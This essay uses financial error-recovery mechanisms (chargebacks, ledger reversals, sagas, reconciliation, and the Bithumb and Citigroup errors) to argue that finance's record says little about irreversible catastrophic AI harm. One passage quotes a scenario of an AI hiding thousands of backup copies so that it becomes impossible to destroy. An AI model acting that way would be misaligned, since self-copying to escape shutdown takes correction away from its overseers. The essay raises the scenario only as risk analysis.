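# Reversibility in financial software risk control and its bearing on catastrophic AI risk

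## The claim that finance is safe because errors can be undone

Banks, brokers and card networks run on software that fails regularly, yet most of the failures do little lasting damage. One explanation is reversibility, meaning that a firm that finds a wrong transaction can often cancel it, enter an opposite one, or repay whoever lost money. This matters outside finance because finance's track record can look like evidence that complex automated systems generally fail safely. That inference is hard to extend to catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI), which might be impossible to undo and leave nobody to compensate.

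Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, wrote that "the financial system is secure mainly because almost any transaction can be undone" (Lampson, 2013). The sentence is from the abstract of *Retroactive Security*, a talk he gave several times from 2012 onwards.

### Lampson's retroactive security

In *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson (2015) argued against his field's reliance on access control, the software that decides in advance who may do what to which file or account. He called access control a failure because its job is to say no, which stops people from working. They then loosen the controls, usually too far, and no one notices until there is a disaster.

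He instead proposed retroactive security, which focuses on finding and punishing the offender and repairing the damaged data after a breach. It keeps access control, but in a coarser form. Authentication (establishing who made a request) and auditing (recording what each party did) become the most important features, because punishment and repair both require knowing who did what.

This scheme relies on both deterrence and undoing. Burglars stay out of Lampson's house, he says, because they fear jail. In an earlier version of the argument, Lampson (2009) listed fines, firing and jail as punishments, then added that undoing the action is often enough, and called this the financial system's "main tool for security". Only undoing applies directly to software errors. Fear of a fine may make a firm take more care, but punishment can't deter a defect in its code. Lampson's subject was attacks,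 though Microsoft's description of *Retroactive Security* extends the point about finance to "mistakes or breaks".

The economic reasoning is older than the talk. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson weighs the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which he defines as the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. If recovering from a fraudulent payment costs $100 and one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the risk is 10 cents per payment, and a safeguard that costs more than that per payment isn't worth buying. The formula requires a finite cost of recovery, so it can't be applied to a loss that nobody can recover from.

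According to a blog post from the 2012 conference, also titled *Retroactive Security*, the audience listened with "a fair degree of astonishment", and some asked about particular critical scenarios. Lampson replied that retroactive security would not be perfect but would improve on the current state. That is a fair answer about average losses, but it is weak when a single loss could be too large to survive.

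He makes a claim about proportions when he writes "mainly", but he gives no loss figures to support it. In *Computer Security in the Real World* he says that no accurate data exist on what security failures cost. He infers that they cost little from people's unwillingness to spend much on preventing them. This evidence is indirect, and undoing, deterrence or luck could explain low losses about equally well.

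### One card payment

How far this claim is true depends on what "undone" means at each stage of a transaction. Suppose a customer buys shoes for $60 with a credit card. The sale also involves the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, and the acquiring bank, which handles card payments for the merchant. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes the payment's path in two handbooks for its examiners, *Merchant Processing* (2014) and *Payment Systems* (2021).

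The instruction for a card sale starts at the till, where the terminal sends the card details and the amount to the acquiring bank, which forwards them through the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks the account's status, the credit limit and whether anyone has reported the card stolen, then approves or declines. Until it answers, the customer can walk away and the bank can stop the sale. Once it approves, the merchant hands over the goods. This is the closest a card sale comes to execution, although no money has yet moved between the banks.

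In the next step, clearing, the acquiring bank sends the final transaction data to the issuing bank, which posts the charge to the cardholder's account. Settlement then transfers the money to the recipient and ends the obligation. The issuing bank pays the network's settlement bank over Fedwire, a real-time transfer system run by the US Federal Reserve. The settlement bank pays the acquiring bank, which pays the merchant. The acquiring bank has the last chance to stop the money before the merchant gets it, because its fraud staff can hold back funds from a suspicious sale. Afterwards the parties reconcile their separate records of the sale and correct what does not match.

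By now the payment between the banks is irrevocable, but the customer can still get the $60 back. The merchant may agree to a refund. If it refuses, the cardholder has 60 days from receiving the statement to dispute the charge with the issuing bank, which posts a temporary credit and asks the merchant for documents. If the bank upholds the dispute, it charges the amount back to the merchant. This chargeback is a second payment in the opposite direction and leaves the original settlement in place.

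A chargeback can also shift a loss to someone else rather than eliminate it. If a thief bought the shoes with a stolen card, the cardholder recovers everything, but the merchant loses both the shoes and the $60. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the acquiring bank must pay. The OCC warns that chargeback losses can drain a bank's earnings and capital within days and cause it to fail. Lampson's sentence therefore describes the cardholder's position better than that of all the parties taken together.

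### One share trade

FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, explains that a broker first checks an order, mostly with software, against the law, regulations and its own policies, and can refuse it. The customer can also cancel the order, but only while it is pending, as the broker Folio Institutional explains in *How do I cancel a window trade before it is executed*.

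The order is executed when an exchange or another trading venue matches it with a seller, or when a wholesale dealer fills it from its own inventory. After that, neither side can back out alone, and a request to cancel has to go to the venue. The customer receives a confirmation, and FINRA advises customers to contact the firm immediately about any entry they did not authorise.

The trade then goes to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), the clearing house for US shares. According to NSCC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), more than 50 trading venues send it data every day, mostly on trades they have already matched. Once NSCC has validated such a trade, it guarantees settlement by becoming the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. The trade therefore settles even if one of the original parties defaults.

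NSCC also nets the trades, combining all of a member firm's purchases and sales of one security into a single amount to deliver or receive. *Key Advances in Clearance and Settlement*, from NSCC's parent company DTCC, reports that over 28 days in late 2018, netting reduced an average of $326 billion in gross obligations to $32 billion. After netting, the customer's 25 shares are no longer a separate parcel that someone could hold back. Anyone who corrects the trade at this point has to change the totals of the firms on both sides.

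Trades settle on the next business day, the US standard since 28 May 2024 (SEC, *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*). The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central record of securities holdings, moves the shares from the selling firm's account to NSCC's and then to the buying firm's. The selling firm can no longer revoke the delivery once the shares leave its account. For the buying firm, the delivery generally becomes final when it is clear that NSCC has the buying firm's money. DTC permits no reversals after the end-of-day settlement is complete (DTC, 2026).

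Correcting a mistake found on the third day therefore takes a new trade or a payment. If the customer never wanted the 25 shares and sells them at $9, the customer no longer holds the shares but has lost $25. If the broker's software caused the purchase, the broker can reimburse the customer, but then the broker bears the loss.

The two paths differ most in timing. The cardholder's best protection begins after the money has moved and lasts for weeks. The investor's chance to cancel mostly ends at execution, and after that the cost of a correction depends on the market price. The claim that "almost any transaction can be undone" fits both only if undoing includes repaying. Even then, it fits some newer channels badly. The OCC notes that a payment on the instant payment network that US banks jointly own is irrevocable once sent.

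### Software defects, input errors and fraud

Losses in finance come from several sources, and a high recovery rate for one is weak evidence about the others. A software defect makes a program do something its operators did not intend, a human input error gives a working program the wrong instruction, and in a fraud somebody intends the loss.

The number of successful chargebacks is a poor measure of how often finance recovers from bad software, because card disputes also arise from other problems. The OCC sorts chargebacks into technical ones, which include bank processing errors; clerical ones, such as duplicate billing or a wrong amount; fraud; and quality, where the customer says the goods never arrived as promised. A quality dispute need not involve any error in the payment system, and a duplicate bill may come from a clerk's mistake or from a program that sent the same message twice.

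The US trading firm Knight Capital put new software into use on 1 August 2012, four weeks after the blog post about Lampson's talk. An algorithm went out of control and lost the firm an enormous sum within minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Whatever You Do, Don't Push the Button*, not much can be done about such a failure, particularly when regulators refuse to reverse the trades. Lampson's "almost any" overstated how reversible this type of loss is.

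Quartz's *Fat finger trades* describes a case with the opposite outcome. The cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex accidentally paid $24 million in fees on a $100,000 transaction, using a system whose records nobody can rewrite. It got the money back because the recipient was on good terms with the exchange and chose to return it. No one can count on such goodwill as a control.

Fraud differs from bugs and typing mistakes because the thief tries to prevent recovery. He picks the payment channel that is hardest to reverse and moves the money on before the victim notices. The party that gains from a bug or typing mistake is often an honest firm with a known address. Evidence about fraud losses may therefore understate how well finance recovers from its own errors.

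### The argument in five premises

The reasoning that runs from finance to AI has five steps:

1. Financial software fails often.
2. The net harm stays small largely because institutions undo the errors or repay the losses.
3. Undoing and repaying need certain conditions: a trustworthy record, timely detection, a reachable recipient, a restorable or replaceable loss, and a correcting institution that survives the error.
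4. Catastrophic AI harm would not meet those conditions.
5. Finance's record therefore does not show that anyone can keep such harm rare or small.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the dependence claim, which is that financial systems tolerate software errors mainly because people can undo the errors or repay the losses. Premises 4 and 5 make up the non-transfer claim, which is that finance's record provides little evidence about AI catastrophe, because nobody could undo or compensate for such harm. Premise 3 connects the two claims.

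The parts of this argument come from different people. Lampson supports the first premise in general terms, saying that all software has bugs and that people add more when they configure it. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the Future of Life Institute that finance is "an especially vulnerable sector" and easy to disrupt. The second premise is also Lampson's, but he was explaining security against attackers, while the dependence claim is about errors.

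Part of the fourth premise appears in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord. *Uphold Voluntarism* quotes his description of an AI system that hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers and becomes "practically impossible to destroy". Ord is discussing whether anyone could stop the cause of the harm, and he does not compare this with finance. Neither he nor Lampson makes the inference in premise 5 in these passages, so the argument as a whole should not be attributed to either man.

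Lampson does make exceptions to relying on undoing. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, he observes that people pay for safe deposit boxes when they own things that are expensive or hard to replace. He also says that avoiding mistakes matters more in national security, because the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish an attacker. In 2009 he proposed that each user keep two separate machines, a loosely guarded one that the user can reset to a known state after trouble and a strictly guarded one for whatever the user cannot bear to lose. These exceptions, which concern losses that are hard to restore or offenders whom no court can reach, come close to premises 3 and 4 without the references to AI.

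The two named claims can fail separately, and a little arithmetic makes the reason plain. Let *r* be the recovery rate, the share of a gross loss that someone later reverses or repays. Then

net loss = (1 − *r*) × gross loss.

A bank whose errors cost $100 million in a year and which recovers 90 per cent has the same $10 million net loss as a bank that blocks most errors before they execute, loses $10 million to the rest and recovers nothing. Only the first bank fits the dependence claim. If finance as a whole is more like the first, the same software would lose the full $100 million in a setting where *r* is zero. If finance is more like the second, its record is evidence that prevention works, and premise 5 would no longer follow from premise 4, because prevention does not need the harm to be reversible.

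The recovery rate *r* also depends on whose loss we count. When the broker pays its customer the $25, the customer recovers 100 per cent of the loss, but the broker and customer together recover nothing unless whoever gained from the mistaken trade returns the money.

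## What it means to undo a transaction

The recovery rate does not distinguish between a payment that a bank reversed and one for which it reimbursed the customer. That is usually good enough for adding up a firm's losses, but "undoing" a transaction can mean at least four different operations, which restore different things.

### Four kinds of undoing

Suppose a bank's program credits Ann with $500 that should have gone to Bob. If the bank catches the mistake before the program finishes, it can perform a rollback, which restores the system to its state before the operation. Ann's balance returns to what it was, and nobody outside the bank has seen the change.

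If the bank finds the mistake the next morning, it will normally post a compensating entry, a new $500 debit that cancels the credit, as accountants do with a reversing entry. This corrects Ann's balance and leaves both entries on the record, but it doesn't undo what happened overnight. If Ann saw the $500 and paid a bill with it, her account is now overdrawn.

Legal cancellation changes who has a right to the money and affects account balances only indirectly. A court, a contract or a market's rules may cancel the transfer's legal effect, so that title to the $500 returns to whoever held it before. Someone still has to collect the money, which Ann may already have spent.

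Finally, if Ann has disappeared, the bank can give Bob $500 of its own. This is compensation, which gives the injured party something of equal worth without restoring the original state. Bob is as well off as he should have been, but Ann still has the stray $500 and the bank is $500 poorer.

Compensating entries and compensation are easy to confuse because their names are similar. A compensating entry corrects a record, while compensation pays the victim, and either can happen without the other.

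### Commit and real actions

Much of the theory of rollback comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray. His paper *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) bases the idea on contract law, where two parties negotiate and then become bound at a definite moment. In a computer, a transaction is a group of actions that is atomic, meaning that either all of the actions take effect or none do; consistent, meaning that it obeys the system's rules; and durable, meaning that its effects survive later failures. A transfer of $500, for example, subtracts the money from one account and then adds it to another. If the transfer were not atomic and the machine stopped between the two steps, the $500 would be missing from both accounts.

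Rollback depends on a log, where the program records the old and new values whenever it makes a change. If the transaction fails partway, the recovery software follows the log backwards and restores each old value. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth so he could retrace his steps. Rollback restores the recorded values, but it can't undo effects the transaction has already had outside the system.

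A system can roll back a transaction only until it commits, which happens when the system records in its log that the transaction is complete. After that, Gray wrote, its effects "can only be altered by running further transactions". This is because the system hides a transaction's changes from all other transactions until it commits, but afterwards other people may have relied on them. If Ann's $500 credit has committed and she has used it to pay her landlord, rolling back the credit would mean rolling back the rent payment, and then whatever the landlord did with the money.

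Durability therefore protects a wrong entry as well as a right one. Gray expected that even on perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because someone had typed the wrong data or lacked authorisation. If the system detects the error in time, it aborts the transaction and little harm follows. Otherwise, the transaction commits like any other.

Gray also sorted actions by whether a program can undo them. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone and must be if the transaction aborts. Real actions can't be undone. His examples were operating a cash dispenser and moving an aeroplane's wings, and in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

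Software can postpone a real action, Gray's term for one that cannot be undone. In his design, the system logs the instruction to dispense cash and carries it out only once the transaction has committed. This prevents a cash machine from paying out on a withdrawal that then fails, but it does not help when a withdrawal commits by mistake. Gray classed commit itself as a real action, so on his account every completed financial transaction contains an irreversible step, and what a bank calls a reversal is a second transaction.

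### Sagas and replays

Gray's method suited transactions that lasted a second or two. He saw that it "crumbles" for a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel, because each booking commits separately in another company's system. If the customer calls off the trip, the agent has to cancel the bookings one by one.

*What Is Saga Pattern?*, a glossary entry by the database vendor Tacnode, traces the usual solution to Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga is a long transaction split into shorter transactions that commit separately, each with a compensating transaction to cancel it. If one of the shorter transactions fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed ones in reverse order.

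Take a customer in New York who asks a broker to buy shares in Paris:

1. The broker debits $1,100 from the customer's account.
2. It exchanges the $1,100 for €1,000, at $1.10 per euro.
3. It sends an order to buy €1,000 of shares, but the exchange has halted trading and rejects the order.

The third step never committed, so there is nothing to cancel. The broker reverses the second step by selling the €1,000, now at $1.095 per euro, and gets $1,095. It then reverses the first step by crediting the customer's account. If T stands for a step and C for its compensating transaction, the full history is T1, T2, C2, C1. The order matters because C1 pays out the dollars that C2 brings in. If the broker ran C1 first, it would be lending the customer money until it sold the euros.

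Every step worked as designed, but $5 is missing, and either the customer or the broker has to bear the loss. The customer's balance was also $1,100 lower for a while, and if a rent payment bounced in the meantime, C1 does not undo that. A compensating transaction can also fail. For that case, Gray suggested a program that sends a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

A saga deals with a step that fails visibly. Defective software is often worse, because every step succeeds but the result is wrong. In the early 2000s two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, designed a form of undo that could handle this, called rewind, repair and replay. The operator rewinds the entire system, programs included, to a time before the error and repairs the defect. The system then replays everything its users have done since that time, so that they keep their legitimate work.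 For the replay to make sense after a repair, the log has to record what each user was trying to do ("delete this message") rather than which bytes changed on the disk.

The designers' test case was e-mail. If a virus gets into a mail server, the operator rewinds the server to before the virus arrived, installs a filter and replays the day's mail, and the filter discards the infected message. But a user may already have read that message and forwarded it. The designers accepted that this problem has no complete cure. The operator can ignore the discrepancy, leave a note explaining it, or extend the undo to the outside systems that received the message. The operator can also delay outgoing messages so that they can still be stopped if someone finds an error. The business day between a share trade and its settlement gives a little of the same protection, since the shares have not yet been transferred.

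### The five conditions for undoing

Each of these methods can break down, and the ways in which they do so give the five conditions in the third premise.

The first requirement for undoing a transaction is a trustworthy record, since nobody can restore an earlier state without knowing what it was. Gray wanted the log kept on several devices that would not fail at the same time.

Detecting a committed error quickly matters because other people keep basing new transactions on it. One early proposal was to track every transaction that depended on a wrong value so that the system could correct them all. Gray reported a finding that the information needed for this grows exponentially.

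Once value has left the account where an error put it, the institution can undo the transaction only if it can reach the recipient. It must either control the account that now holds the value or find a court that can order the holder to return it.

Undoing a transaction also requires that what was lost can be restored or replaced. Dollars, euros and ordinary shares are replaceable because one unit is as good as another. A manufacturer can't restore a wrongly drilled sheet of metal but can replace it. If the only copy of a family photograph is destroyed, nobody can restore or replace it.

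Lastly, the correcting institution has to survive the error. Somebody must read the log, make the corrections and pay for whatever doesn't come back.

Not every remedy needs all five. A rollback before commit doesn't need a reachable recipient, because nothing has been sent. A solvent bank can compensate Bob without finding Ann. When a recipient is out of reach, the remedy usually costs more and someone else pays for it. A remedy is much harder to find when the loss is irreplaceable, or when the institution has failed and there is nobody to take over its debts.

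Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. The label "reversible" leaves out how long a transaction can be undone, how much can be recovered, what undoing it costs and who pays. The card customer who bought the $60 shoes has 60 days and can recover everything, mostly at the merchant's expense. The broker's saga took minutes and recovered all but $5.

### Paxos and the 300 trillion tokens

In October 2025 Paxos, which issues PayPal's dollar-backed token PYUSD, mistakenly created 300 trillion PYUSD during an internal transfer. The tokens had a face value of $300 trillion, more than twice the annual output of the world economy. About 22 minutes later Paxos "burned" them, permanently removing them from circulation.

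This was a very large compensating entry. It returned the supply of PYUSD to its proper level, but the blockchain, the shared public record on which the token runs, permanently contains both the creation and the burning. Conditions for undoing the transaction were about as favourable as they could be, because the record was public, Paxos noticed quickly, and the tokens had not left its control. Nobody had paid for them, so nobody needed compensation. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much Paxos could have recovered if strangers had received the tokens and sold them.

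### Bithumb and the 620,000 bitcoin

At about 7 p.m. on 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb was paying out promotional prizes worth 620,000 won (roughly $420) in total. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and Bithumb credited its customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60 trillion won, or more than $40 billion.

Bithumb did not have the bitcoin it credited to customers. Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026) explains that the exchange records customers' trades in its own database, not on the blockchain, so the database can show bitcoin that the exchange doesn't hold. According to its latest quarterly report, Bithumb held 42,794 bitcoin, of which only 175 were its own.

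Some recipients sold at once, and the price on Bithumb fell from about 98 million won per bitcoin to 81 million. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* summarises the findings of a later examination by the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. Other users lost about 1 billion won because they sold in panic, had standing orders to sell if the price dropped, or had borrowed against bitcoin that their lenders then sold off. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to respond. Its fraud detection system missed the error, which an employee discovered while looking at a test account.

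Some news reports say 695 people received the coins, and others say 249. Digital Today calculated a total of 133 trillion won by multiplying 695 winners by 2,000 bitcoin each, but that would be 1.39 million bitcoin, more than twice the actual total. With 249 recipients, the average is 2,490 bitcoin each, which fits prizes that ranged from 2,000 to 50,000 won. The Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed* reports that about 700 users had bought a prize box but only about 240 had opened one. So 695 is probably the number of participants, whose accounts Bithumb restricted as a precaution, and 249 the number who received bitcoin.

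Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026) reports that Bithumb recovered 618,212 bitcoin, or 99.7 per cent, by correcting its own ledger before the recipients could sell or transfer them. It did not take back the other 1,788 this way because buyers had paid for them. That left Bithumb owing its customers 1,788 more bitcoin than its wallets contained, so it bought coins on other exchanges to make up the difference.

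The next evening the company announced that it had recovered 100 per cent of the coins, according to Financial News' *Bithumb's '60 Trillion Won Bitcoin' Misallocation Incident* (2026). That figure combines two kinds of undoing. The ledger correction took coins back from the people who had wrongly received them. The purchase restored customers' balances at the company's expense, so Bithumb still had to pursue the sellers separately. It recovered 93 per cent of the 1,788 coins within a day or so, and a Turkish news report, *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti*, says that only about seven were outstanding by 10 March.

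Bithumb offered users who had sold at the bottom 110 per cent of the difference between their sale price and a reference price, and gave 20,000 won to everyone who had been logged in at the time. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, puts the total at about 2.5 billion won, well above the Bank of Korea's estimate of the sellers' losses. In principle, Bithumb could have removed the crash from its books by rewinding its ledger to just before 7 p.m., correcting the unit and replaying every order. Compensation was simpler, because customers had already made decisions based on the prices they saw, and some coins or proceeds might have left the exchange.

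Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary committee on 11 February that a step requiring several approvals had been lost during a system upgrade. Financial News' *'60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal' Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that he also admitted the company had not kept a separate account for event payouts. He agreed that the same mistake could in theory have created 10 million bitcoin. The Bank of Korea found that staff could make such payments without a supervisor's approval, and that Bithumb compared its ledger with its wallets only once a day.

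Lee also mentioned two earlier mistaken payouts, both very small, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Bithumb had recovered them. Perhaps this made the weak controls seem less urgent, although his testimony doesn't establish that.

The problem was wider than one company. Regulators inspected the country's five main exchanges, and the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them reconciled their ledgers with their wallets once every 24 hours. The exchanges also lacked adequate means of halting trading when the two didn't match. The commission decided to require a comparison every five minutes, an automatic halt after a large mismatch, and software that blocks a payout in the wrong unit or quantity. That software would have stopped the February error before commit, so nothing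 would have needed to be recovered.

Four users refused to return what they had made from selling the coins, and Bithumb sued them in March. On 27 August the Seoul Central District Court ordered one of them to repay about 194 million won ($140,513), according to The Block's *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from 620,000 BTC fat-finger error* (2026). This first-instance ruling was open to appeal. Bithumb had won a smaller case, over about 5 million won, the day before. The other two suits, for about 500 million and 14.8 million won, were still pending, according to 홍's ZDNet Korea article *빗썸 '비트코인 오지급' 1심 승소* (2026).

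The legal basis is unjust enrichment, the principle that a person who gains something without legal grounds must give it back. Bithumb's position was strong because it had advertised prizes of at most 50,000 won, so no winner could plausibly believe that the prize was 2,000 bitcoin. The August ruling left the sales in place and required the user to hand over the proceeds. In February another Seoul court had gone further in a case brought by the exchange Bybit, whose software had mistakenly credited a user with 15.3 million tether, a token pegged to the dollar, in August 2023. Bybit sued for the 1.74 million it had not recovered, and the court ordered the user to deliver the tokens themselves. That judgment came two and a half years after the error.

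Exchanges have less recourse under criminal law. In 2021 South Korea's Supreme Court acquitted a man who had moved 1.4 billion won worth of mistakenly sent bitcoin to another of his accounts, ruling that cryptocurrency was not "property" under the criminal code. Lawyers disagree about whether that ruling would still protect recipients like Bithumb's customers. If it does, a recipient who keeps the money risks a civil judgment and legal costs but not prison.

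Bithumb's four suits concern about 714 million won, or roughly 0.001 per cent of what it credited. Bithumb corrected its ledger in less than a day, but the first judgments on this small remainder took more than six months. If recipients had withdrawn even a tenth of the credited bitcoin to private wallets, which Bithumb could not have reversed, they would have taken more coins than the exchange held for all its customers. Bithumb would then have had to buy tens of thousands of bitcoin to repay everyone else, and it might have failed before it could.

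## Double-entry accounting and reconciliation

Two of the five conditions for undoing a transaction are a trustworthy record and timely detection. Financial firms get both largely from two old accounting practices. Double-entry bookkeeping enters every transaction in two accounts, so some mistakes show up as a mismatch. Reconciliation compares a firm's records with someone else's.

### A small ledger

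In double entry, each transaction is a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. A debit increases what the firm owns or reduces what it owes, and a credit does the opposite. Take a payment app that keeps all its customers' money in one bank account. Its first four transactions might look like this:

| Transaction | Account debited | Account credited | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner puts in money | Cash at bank | Owner's capital | $1,000 |
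| 2. Ann makes a deposit | Cash at bank | Ann | $500 |
| 3. Bob makes a deposit | Cash at bank | Bob | $300 |
| 4. Ann makes a withdrawal | Ann | Cash at bank | $120 |

To check the ledger, a bookkeeper draws up a trial balance, which lists every account's balance and compares total debits with total credits. Here the app has $1,680 in cash. It owes $1,000 to its owner, $380 to Ann and $300 to Bob, which also comes to $1,680.

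Now suppose the clerk enters Ann's $120 withdrawal correctly in her account but swaps two digits when crediting the cash account and enters $210. Cash falls to $1,590, the other side still adds up to $1,680, and the trial balance is out by $90. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, so an experienced bookkeeper who sees $90 looks for a swap first.

The clerk corrects the $210 by posting a reversing entry, which debits cash with $210 and credits Ann with $120, and then entering the withdrawal again with $120 on both sides. Cash is now $1,680. Nothing has been erased, so all three entries stay in the ledger, and anyone who saw $1,590 in the meantime can find out why it changed. The rule against erasing entries also makes theft harder to hide, since an employee who could erase a mistake could also erase a theft.

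Accounting software can refuse any entry whose two sides differ, or take a single amount and post it to both accounts. This prevents the clerk's slip, but it does nothing about errors that leave the ledger in balance:

- Omission: Bob deposits $300 and nobody enters it.
- A wrong amount on both sides: the app records Bob's deposit as $3,000 in cash and $3,000 owed to Bob.
- The wrong account: the app credits Bob's deposit to Ann.
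- Duplication: the app enters the same deposit twice.
- Offsetting mistakes: one slip makes cash $50 too high and an unrelated slip makes Ann's balance $50 too high.

A defective program will usually post the same wrong figure to both accounts, so a balanced ledger is weak evidence that the software works.

### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned bookkeeping practice into rules for software. Computer security at the time focused on military needs, above all secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, which means preventing fraud or mistakes from corrupting their data.

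The Clark-Wilson model divides data into constrained items, such as Ann's balance, which its rules protect, and unconstrained items, which are everything else. An amount that someone types on a keyboard is unconstrained, so a program has to check it before it can affect a balance. Users can change constrained data only by running programs that an administrator has certified. Each program must take the data from one valid state to another, a change that Clark and Wilson called a well-formed transaction. A program that records Ann's withdrawal must therefore post both sides of it, because changing only her balance would leave the books unbalanced.

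Other programs check that the constrained data are valid at a given moment, as a trial balance does. The system must also identify its users, let each user run only certain programs, and keep a log that users can add to but not alter. The model requires separation of duties, so that no one can complete a transaction alone. In a purchasing department, for instance, one employee orders the goods, another confirms their arrival, and a third pays the supplier.

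If the data start out valid and every permitted program keeps them valid, they remain valid after any number of transactions. But valid data can still be false, as Bob's $3,000 deposit shows. *Commercial Security*, a text on the website of Cambridge University's computer science department, explains that in this model a firm's data represent something outside the computer. Someone can therefore check the data by counting the stock or comparing the ledger with the money the firm holds. The model also depends on the administrator who certifies the programs, and who can miss a bug.

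### Povey's extension

Clark and Wilson's rules mostly prevent wrong changes. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, added a way to allow doubtful changes. In his example, an employee comes in early to print an urgent proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. Only the system administrator may change them back, and the administrator isn't there, so under the usual rules the employee misses the deadline.

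Povey's answer was the partially-formed transaction. The system allows an action, without guaranteeing that it is harmless, if an administrator has already certified a compensating transaction that can return the data to a valid state. Each time the action runs, the system writes to a protected log everything needed to reconstruct and reverse it. The administrator can later decide whether the employee acted reasonably. Users still need authorisation, and the system still blocks actions that Povey classed as dangerous. He built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that recorded file changes so that an administrator could reverse them.

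Povey's method is close to the retroactive security that Lampson later proposed, but Povey made an exception for finance. He thought accounting and financial systems needed well-formed transactions, because the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit of letting people act first. He saw more use for his method in places like hospitals, where refusing someone access can also do harm.

Lampson and Povey can both be right, since a bank can strictly control who changes its ledger and still reverse payments later. But Povey's exception counts against the dependence claim, because it implies that some of finance's reliability comes from preventing errors.

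### How reconciliation works

The payment app can check its ledger against the statement from the bank that holds its cash. The two records have to be independent, because if the bank copied its statement from the app's ledger, they would match even when the ledger was wrong.

Suppose that on Tuesday the bank notifies the app of a $75 deposit from Bob. The connection drops, the bank's system sends the message again, and the app posts the deposit twice. Each posting debits cash and credits Bob by the same amount, so the trial balance shows nothing wrong. That night a program compares the day's entries:

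| Reference | App's ledger | Bank statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $200.00 in | $200.00 in | none |
| 102 | $75.00 in | $75.00 in | none |
| 102 | $75.00 in | no entry | $75.00 |
| 103 | $50.00 out | $50.00 out | none |
| 104 | $108.02 in | $108.00 in | $0.02 |
| 105 | $40.00 in | no entry | $40.00 |
| Net total | $448.02 in | $333.00 in | $115.02 |

The program pairs the entries by a matching key, in this case the reference number. If two firms don't share a reference number, they have to match entries by details such as the date and amount, and may pair the wrong ones.

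Next the program applies a tolerance, the largest difference it will ignore. With a tolerance of five cents, it accepts payment 104, where the two sides rounded a currency conversion differently. But tolerances can also hide errors. A bug that took four cents from each of a million payments a day would cost $40,000 a day, and the difference on each payment would still be within the tolerance.

Deposit 105 reached the app at 11.50 p.m., after the bank had closed its books for the day. This is a timing difference, and the deposit should appear on Wednesday's statement. If it doesn't, someone has to find out why.

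That leaves the second entry for 102, an unexplained difference that accountants call a break. An employee investigates, finds the duplicate and posts a reversing entry for $75. Firms also need escalation rules that send any break above a certain size or age to a manager, who can order further work or halt withdrawals.

A reconciliation break shows that two records disagree but not which one is right. In Britain's Horizon scandal, the Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its faulty software had produced.

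The time between checks matters because customers can withdraw money that isn't theirs before anyone reverses the entry. Suppose the app takes 20,000 deposits a day, averaging $75, and the bug duplicates one in every thousand. That creates 20 false credits a day, worth $1,500. If every recipient withdraws the money at once, then

possible loss = $1,500 × (days between checks + days needed to respond).

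If the staff need an hour to stop the bug after a check finds it, the app could lose about $45,000 with monthly checks and $1,560 with daily ones. Checking every five minutes reduces the possible loss to about $68, of which $62.50 is lost during the hour it takes to respond. Beyond that, responding faster would reduce the loss more than checking more often.

The formula assumes a steady series of small errors. A single enormous error, like Bithumb's credit of 620,000 bitcoin, can put everything at risk between two checks, however frequent they are.

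### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup tried to credit $280 to a customer's account and credited $81 trillion instead. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) traces the error to four payments to Brazil, totalling $280, that a check for sanctions violations had blocked in mid-March. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology staff told an employee to type them into a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

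A second official assigned to check the payment also missed the mistake, so separation of duties did not protect against carelessness in this case. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The bank described the mistake as an input error between two of its own ledger accounts. If the same wrong amount went into both, the ledger still balanced, and the bank could have found the error only by checking the individual balances.

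Detection and reversal worked here, but like Paxos's mistake, this was an easy case. Citigroup controlled both accounts, and the amount was more than 500 times the bank's market value. An extra zero on the $280 would have been much harder to spot. A Citigroup spokesperson also said that the bank could not have executed a payment of this size and that other controls would have kept the money from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). If so, these preventive controls would have contained the error even if nobody had noticed the balances that day.

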